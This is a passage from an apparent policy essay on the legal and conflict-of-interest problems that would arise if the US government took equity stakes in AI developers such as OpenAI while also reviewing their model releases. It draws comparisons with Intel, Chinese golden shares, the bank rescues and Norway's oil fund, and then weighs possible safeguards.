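Wheeler's ruling therefore binds nobody, but other judges may find his reasoning persuasive. A law that lets officials attach conditions to a loan or an export licence doesn't necessarily let them demand part of the company.

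His reason for awarding nothing would be much harder to apply to an AI developer. AIG had no right to a loan, whereas a developer can release a model unless the law forbids it. If officials had no power to hold the model back, the developer could have released it and kept its shares. Even if the hold was lawful, the developer may have given up far more than it gained. A court would have to value avoiding OpenAI's 13-day wait at tens of billions of dollars to find that the company would have lost nothing by giving up a 5% stake in exchange.

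### Who could sue over a stake in an AI company

The developer would have the clearest claim but also the most to lose by suing. It would have agreed to the deal, probably to improve its relations with officials, and it would need their cooperation on its next model. The government would also argue that the developer gave the shares willingly.

A shareholder could try to sue on the company's behalf, as Paisner is doing for Intel. He has to explain why a court should let him act when the directors won't. He argues that Trump's threats left the directors unable to judge the deal independently, and that they benefited from the government's promise to vote with them. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares, so he can succeed without proving that Intel lost money. Commerce moved his suit from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale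 of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). No ruling on the legality of the deal is publicly known. Intel has warned investors that a court could find all or part of the deal "void or voidable".

Lawfare suggests others who might sue over the Nvidia and AMD payments, including rival chipmakers that face new competition in China and American customers whose orders might arrive late. Similar plaintiffs would have a harder time suing over a model release, because a company harmed only by competition from GPT-5.6 would have to show that the government approved the release because of its stake in OpenAI.

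A developer that refused to give up shares and then had its release delayed would be a better plaintiff than any of these. It could sue over its own delay, avoiding the problem that defeated Starr, and nobody could say it had consented. It would still need evidence that officials held back its model because it had refused. If they had approved a similar model from a company that gave up 5% of its shares, a judge would have good reason to make them explain the difference.

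## When the regulator is also a shareholder

If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever delaying a model lowered the company's value. Officials would then have a reason unrelated to safety to approve releases. This assumes that the people who decide on a delay care about the loss or answer to someone who does. That is the least certain part of the argument, because a tester at CAISI gains nothing personally when OpenAI's value rises. Officials might also disregard the loss when making their decision, but the public couldn't easily tell whether they had, because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

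### What a delay would cost the fund

If a delay cut OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion by 1%, the company would lose $8.52 billion in value, and a fund with 5% of the shares would lose $426 million. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same 1% drop would cost the fund $625 million.

The 1% is only an assumption. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so there is no market price to measure how the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 affected their value. A rough check is to assume that the wait delayed all of OpenAI's future earnings by 13 days. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 0.36% less, and the fund would lose about $150 million at March's valuation. That estimate is probably too high for the wait itself, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, but it could be too low if customers left for good or investors expected more delays.

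These sums are small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year, or $426 million roughly every half hour. A president deciding whether a model could help criminals shut down hospitals shouldn't be moved by that amount, but he might care about the share price for other reasons. Lincicome (2026), a critic of the stakes at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that Trump took a "victory lap" in June after Intel's shares had risen more than sixfold in ten months. An official who has claimed credit for a rising share price has a reason to avoid decisions that would lower it.

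Voters might also oppose delays if they received a share of AI profits. *The State Buys In* (2026), an analysis for large investors by Universal Asset Owners, predicts that a fund paying dividends to citizens would build a political constituency for those profits. A payment of $6 a year from a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably be too small to do that, but the $1,000 a year that Sanders' office hopes for might be enough, and households that relied on it could come to resent any delay.

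### The Treasury already shares in the profits

The government has a financial interest in OpenAI's success even without shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. On $100 of pre-tax profit, it would collect $21. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remaining $79, or $3.95, raising its total interest by less than a fifth, to $24.95. Few people think that taxing drug companies' profits makes the Food and Drug Administration unfit to review their drugs, and it is hard to see why another $3.95 per $100 of profit should disqualify officials from reviewing AI models.

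Governments do regulate industries that bring them revenue. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post opposing the 5% proposal, concedes that Britain promoted electric cars while collecting tax on fossil fuels and that governments tightly control the cigarettes they tax.

I think this objection is correct about the size of a 5% stake. It fails for Sanders' plan, since a 50% stake would add $39.50 to the $21 in tax on every $100 of profit. It also depends on OpenAI paying tax at the full rate. Universal Asset Owners put the company's expected loss for 2026 at roughly $14 billion, and a company can deduct past losses from part of its later profits, so the Treasury may wait years for its $21, while the shares already have value.

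A more important difference is that the tax also applies to OpenAI's rivals. If a delay moves $1 billion of pre-tax profit from OpenAI to Anthropic, the Treasury collects $210 million either way, but a fund that owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic loses $39.5 million. The fund would gain the same amount if officials delayed Anthropic's model and the same profit moved to OpenAI. Owning part of one company therefore gives officials a reason to delay its competitors' models as well as to let its own through.

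In June, Lutnick's order took Fable 5 off the market while OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. If the Commerce Department had owned 5% of OpenAI, as it owns part of Intel, Anthropic could have accused Lutnick of a financial motive, and he would have struggled to disprove it. Customers might also see a stake as an endorsement. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval".

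The loss on shares is also easier to see than any loss of tax revenue. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so if the government owned some and announced a delay, newspapers could report the public's loss that evening. Any fall in tax receipts would come much later and be mixed with the receipts from every other company, so nobody could trace it to the delay.

### Officials who interfere too much

Ownership could give officials another way to press a company over its products, speech or politics. Lincicome reports that the government has already used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois.

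Company documents from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, show how much influence a tiny stake can carry. In April 2021 three Chinese state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1% of its main Chinese unit, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. The stake let them nominate one of the unit's three directors, and the seat went to Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the internet regulator's division for online commentary. The other directors could outvote Wu on some business matters, but the unit couldn't appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as its chief censor, without his approval. He could also chair a committee on content safety or choose its chair.

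Those powers came from the unit's bylaws, so an American stake would include them only if the developer agreed to similar terms. American officials do take an interest in models' output, though. In July 2025 Trump used the government's power as a customer, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. As an owner, the government could make the same demand in private and hint that it might otherwise vote against the directors or sell its shares. A developer would find it harder to prove coercion under *Vullo*, because ordinary investors make such threats too.

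If OpenAI quietly changed ChatGPT's answers about a politician to please the government, its new shareholder, users probably couldn't sue the company for violating their free-speech rights. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak because the government created it by law and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not give the government that power.

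### What an owner could learn

An owner may get information and a say in decisions that a regulator lacks. The law professor Angela Zhang gives the example of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, in *China's golden tech grab* (Oman Observer, 2022). China's internet regulator, the CAC, advised Didi to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing its shares in New York. Didi listed anyway in June 2021, raising $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually left the exchange. Zhang suggests that a state representative with a veto might have stopped the listing and spared investors their losses.

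A government director at an AI developer could likewise object to a launch months in advance, before customers had built the model into their products. But Zhang also points out that a director can veto only what the board discusses, and most regulation concerns a company's daily operations. A government director might not have heard about the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face. Directors also owe loyalty to the company, so one who learned of a danger might not be free to share confidential details with CAISI.

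Congress could require the same information from every developer, including those in which the government holds no shares. Until then, a stake might be a useful substitute if it comes with a board seat or a right to information. Intel's agreement includes neither, so a stake in OpenAI on those terms would create the conflict of interest without giving the government access to the information.

### How regulators treat publicly owned facilities

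The best data on enforcement come from US power plants, hospitals and water utilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same environmental laws. Its air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011. Its drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons adjust for past violations, local incomes and differences between states, among other factors.

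Public power plants and hospitals were about 20% more likely than private ones to be in the most serious class of violators. Public water utilities committed 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more testing and reporting violations. When public power plants and hospitals broke the air-pollution rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine them. The gaps in other kinds of enforcement were smaller, and chance could explain them.

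There is good evidence of leniency over fines, but financial interest probably doesn't explain it. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, while federal and state agencies enforced the law, so the enforcers mostly had no money of their own at stake. Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. Public agencies have allies in government and a better chance of overturning a penalty, and a fine on a public hospital falls on the people the regulator is supposed to serve.

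These reasons apply weakly to a 5% stake, because OpenAI would still seek profits for private owners, who would bear 95% of any fine. The company might gain an ally in the White House, but companies can win political help without giving up shares. *Politics and Finance*, a survey of research by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), reports that political influence helps banks secure leniency from their regulators.

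General Motors is a closer comparison, since the government owned part of a company whose products it regulated for safety. Patterson and Mallaby recount in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the government held about 60% of GM after the financial crisis and sold its last shares in 2013. Two months after that sale, GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches that had caused fatal crashes. The federal road-safety regulator had considered investigating in 2010, when the government was GM's largest owner, and decided against it. But it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares. Ownership therefore can't explain the original failure to investigate, though it made the later one look suspicious.

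### China's 1% shares

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has punished a company in which it has an interest. In April 2020 the social-media company Weibo sold 1% of its shares to an entity owned by an investment fund that the CAC and the finance ministry had set up. Zhang reports that the CAC fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021 and again that December. The 44 fines totaled just over $2 million, so a 1% owner's share of the loss was about $20,000. The case shows that a stake doesn't guarantee leniency, but the loss was too small to indicate how a regulator would behave with $426 million at risk.

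There are also signs of favourable treatment. Sources told Reuters that these shares can help a company obtain licences to distribute news and video, according to the Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*. This is relevant to AI because the CAC also approves chatbots before launch. Its fund had invested in ByteDance and the AI company SenseTime, which were both in the first group to open chatbots to the public in August 2023, but so were Baidu and other companies with no known investment from the fund. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of approval times for companies with and without the shares, which would be the most useful study for judging OpenAI's proposal.

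### How politics shaped the bank rescues

Political influence can also affect which companies the government invests in. During the financial crisis, the Treasury bought shares worth $205 billion in 707 banks and other financial institutions. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) traced the applications of 537 listed firms, about 90% of those eligible. Firms with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved, after adjusting for size and financial health. Firms based in the district of a member of a key House finance committee were 6.3 points more likely to be approved.

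To test whether connected firms were simply more important to the economy, Duchin and Sosyura looked at firms whose connections had ended before the programme began, and found that these old connections made little difference. After the programme, the 25% of recipients with the strongest connections had quarterly share returns 1.4 percentage points lower, relative to the market, than the 25% with the weakest. This counts against the idea that connections gave officials better information about which banks deserved help.

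The study examined how officials chose which banks to invest in, so it can't show that they regulated those banks more gently afterwards. For AI, it suggests that connections could influence a fund whose managers can choose among developers. Requiring every developer above a certain size to contribute would reduce that risk, although companies would lobby over the threshold.

### The American stakes of 2025 and 2026

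No academic study of the Trump administration's stakes appears to exist yet, so the evidence comes from journalists and critics. Lincicome reports that Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to have chips made in Intel's factories when he was at the White House in August 2025 asking for a tariff exemption, which Apple later received. The government took its Intel stake that same August. Lincicome also notes that the rocket-motor unit of the defence company L3Harris won two large contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in the unit. It might have won them anyway, because the Pentagon wanted more missile motors.

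According to a Cato analysis, Intel's market value was $268 billion higher than if its shares had risen in line with the chip industry over the year. Lincicome attributes a good part of that to politics and some to the company's own recovery. If half of it came from investors expecting the government to help a company it partly owns, that expectation added about $13 billion to the value of the government's 9.9% stake.

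Lincicome's examples show officials acting as salesmen for companies the government partly owns, but none shows an agency relaxing a safety rule for one. In a podcast with Patterson, Mallaby argues that OpenAI wants the same sales help before it sells shares to the public. An administration that had promoted OpenAI's models to customers would find it embarrassing to declare the next one too dangerous to release.

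A political premium can also disappear. Before the midterms, market strategists warned that scrutiny in Washington and the courts could reverse much of the rise in these companies' shares, according to Fortune (2026). In China, minority state ownership seems to put investors off. *Entrepreneurial finance meets government investment at initial public offering*, a study of 274 Chinese listings, found that it was associated with weaker initial public offerings. Those stakes were not the special shares in internet companies, so the comparison with ByteDance or OpenAI is loose.

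### How the OECD and Norway keep the roles apart

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments in its voluntary *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (last revised in 2024) to keep their role as owner clearly separate from their role as regulator, and preferably to give all their shares to one central body. The guidelines generally wouldn't cover a passive stake of less than 10% held through an independent manager, but the reason for separating the roles applies to a small stake too.

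Patterson and Mallaby put the US government's stakes in companies at $26.7 billion, spread across three departments and a federal finance agency, and say that no single person or body is responsible for the whole. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also decides which chips Intel may export. If it accepted OpenAI shares, it would own part of a company whose models it tests through CAISI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the lead auditor of a frontier developer hold none of that developer's shares directly, a standard Commerce would then not meet.

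Norway keeps the roles much further apart. Its parliament passes the law governing the country's oil fund, the finance ministry sets the investment rules, and a branch of the central bank picks the shares. The fund can't hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. It also invests only abroad, which is probably its best protection against conflicts of interest, because Norwegian regulators rarely make decisions that affect one foreign company's value. An American fund of AI shares couldn't follow that rule.

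The oil company Equinor is a better guide, since Norway owns 67% of it and also regulates it. The trade ministry manages the shares, the energy ministry handles licences, and a separate agency oversees safety. In 2010 the safety agency found serious failings in how the company, then called Statoil, had planned a well that it lost control of, and ordered improvements. So a regulator can act against a company that its own government mostly owns, though one order doesn't show that it treats Equinor as strictly as it treats Shell.

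### Safeguards and how each can fail

An independent manager could stop officials from using the fund's votes and from being influenced by its interests through daily contact. But the officials who review models would still know what the fund owned, and politicians can change a manager's instructions. The wish to keep profitable shares influenced policy even in Norway, where parliament paused the oil fund's ethical exclusions in November 2025 while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell shares in the largest technology companies.

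Making the government's shares non-voting would limit interference but not remove the conflict of interest, because the government would lose just as much if the share price fell. Even an owner with no votes "still has the regulator's phone", as Universal Asset Owners put it. Officials who want something from OpenAI can still reach its chief executive directly.

Equal percentage stakes in every leading developer would weaken the motive to favour one over another. If $1 billion of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, a fund with 5% of each would lose nothing. But the two stakes would differ in value. If Anthropic were worth the $900 billion investors valued it at in the spring, a 1% fall in each company's value would cost the fund $625 million at OpenAI and $450 million at Anthropic.

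A broader fund would also have more to lose from rules that affect the whole industry. With 5% of six companies worth a combined $16 trillion, it would lose $8 billion if a general pause cut their value by 1%. Officials would have a reason to be strict with start-ups and open-weight developers outside the fund that might take business from its companies. I would still prefer equal stakes to a stake in OpenAI alone, because there are so few rivals that favouring one would directly hurt the others.

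Congress could forbid the fund's managers to contact anyone who reviews releases. In January 2009, the Treasury similarly restricted lobbyists' contacts about applications for bank investments, but it had already paid out most of the money. Auditors later found records of outside inquiries about 56 firms' applications.

Personal connections are harder to police. *Political connections and informed trading* (2021) looked at how directors and officers bought shares in their own banks before the rescue programme. In its sample of 225 banks and 1,062 board members, heavier buying at politically connected banks went with larger share-price gains when the government later announced its investment, but there was no such link at other banks. The pattern suggests that some board members had learned of the investments early, though it doesn't prove that anyone leaked. News of a coming delay would be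 just as valuable to someone trading Anthropic's shares. A ban on contact also can't stop reviewers from looking up the share price, and it would prevent an owner from passing on the inside information that is supposed to justify the stake.

If the fund published its holdings, outsiders could compare them with the government's decisions on releases. They can't easily do this for the existing stakes. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Patterson and Mallaby that he had built his list of deals partly because the details were so hard to find. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, lists notice to Congress, conflict-of-interest reviews and caps on the size of a stake among possible guardrails. But disclosure also makes losses more visible, so an official who announced a delay would face more criticism for it.

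Shares that officials own personally need separate rules. Federal law makes it a crime for most executive-branch employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president. Lincicome notes that Trump has disclosed many trades in Intel and other companies connected with the government's stakes.

Recusal, the standard remedy for a conflict of interest, is less useful when the conflict belongs to a whole government, which can't hand the decision to a colleague as an employee can. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage evaluators' financial conflicts, but that political ones are harder to identify and contain. Congress could leave the technical finding to outside evaluators with no shares in any developer. They would need protection from officials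 who could cancel their licences, as well as from the companies they test.

Fixed sale dates would stop officials from selling just before they announced a delay, but would also give them a financial reason not to order a delay shortly before a sale. If a fund sold a tenth of its $62.5 billion OpenAI stake every December, a November delay that cut the price by 1% would lose it $62.5 million on that sale. Many small sales over the year would reduce this risk, though a later government could still postpone them. Hillman said officials were paying very little attention to how they would sell the stakes they already had.

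If the purpose is to share wealth, the fund could sell all its AI shares soon after receiving them and buy a broad index of American companies. Suppose OpenAI made up 2% of that index. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would then cost a $62.5 billion fund $12.5 million instead of $625 million, and the government's interest would be much more like its interest as a tax collector. The government would also give up any special voice in OpenAI's decisions, which Sanders would not accept. Until OpenAI lists its shares, the fund would also have to find private buyers for its OpenAI stake.
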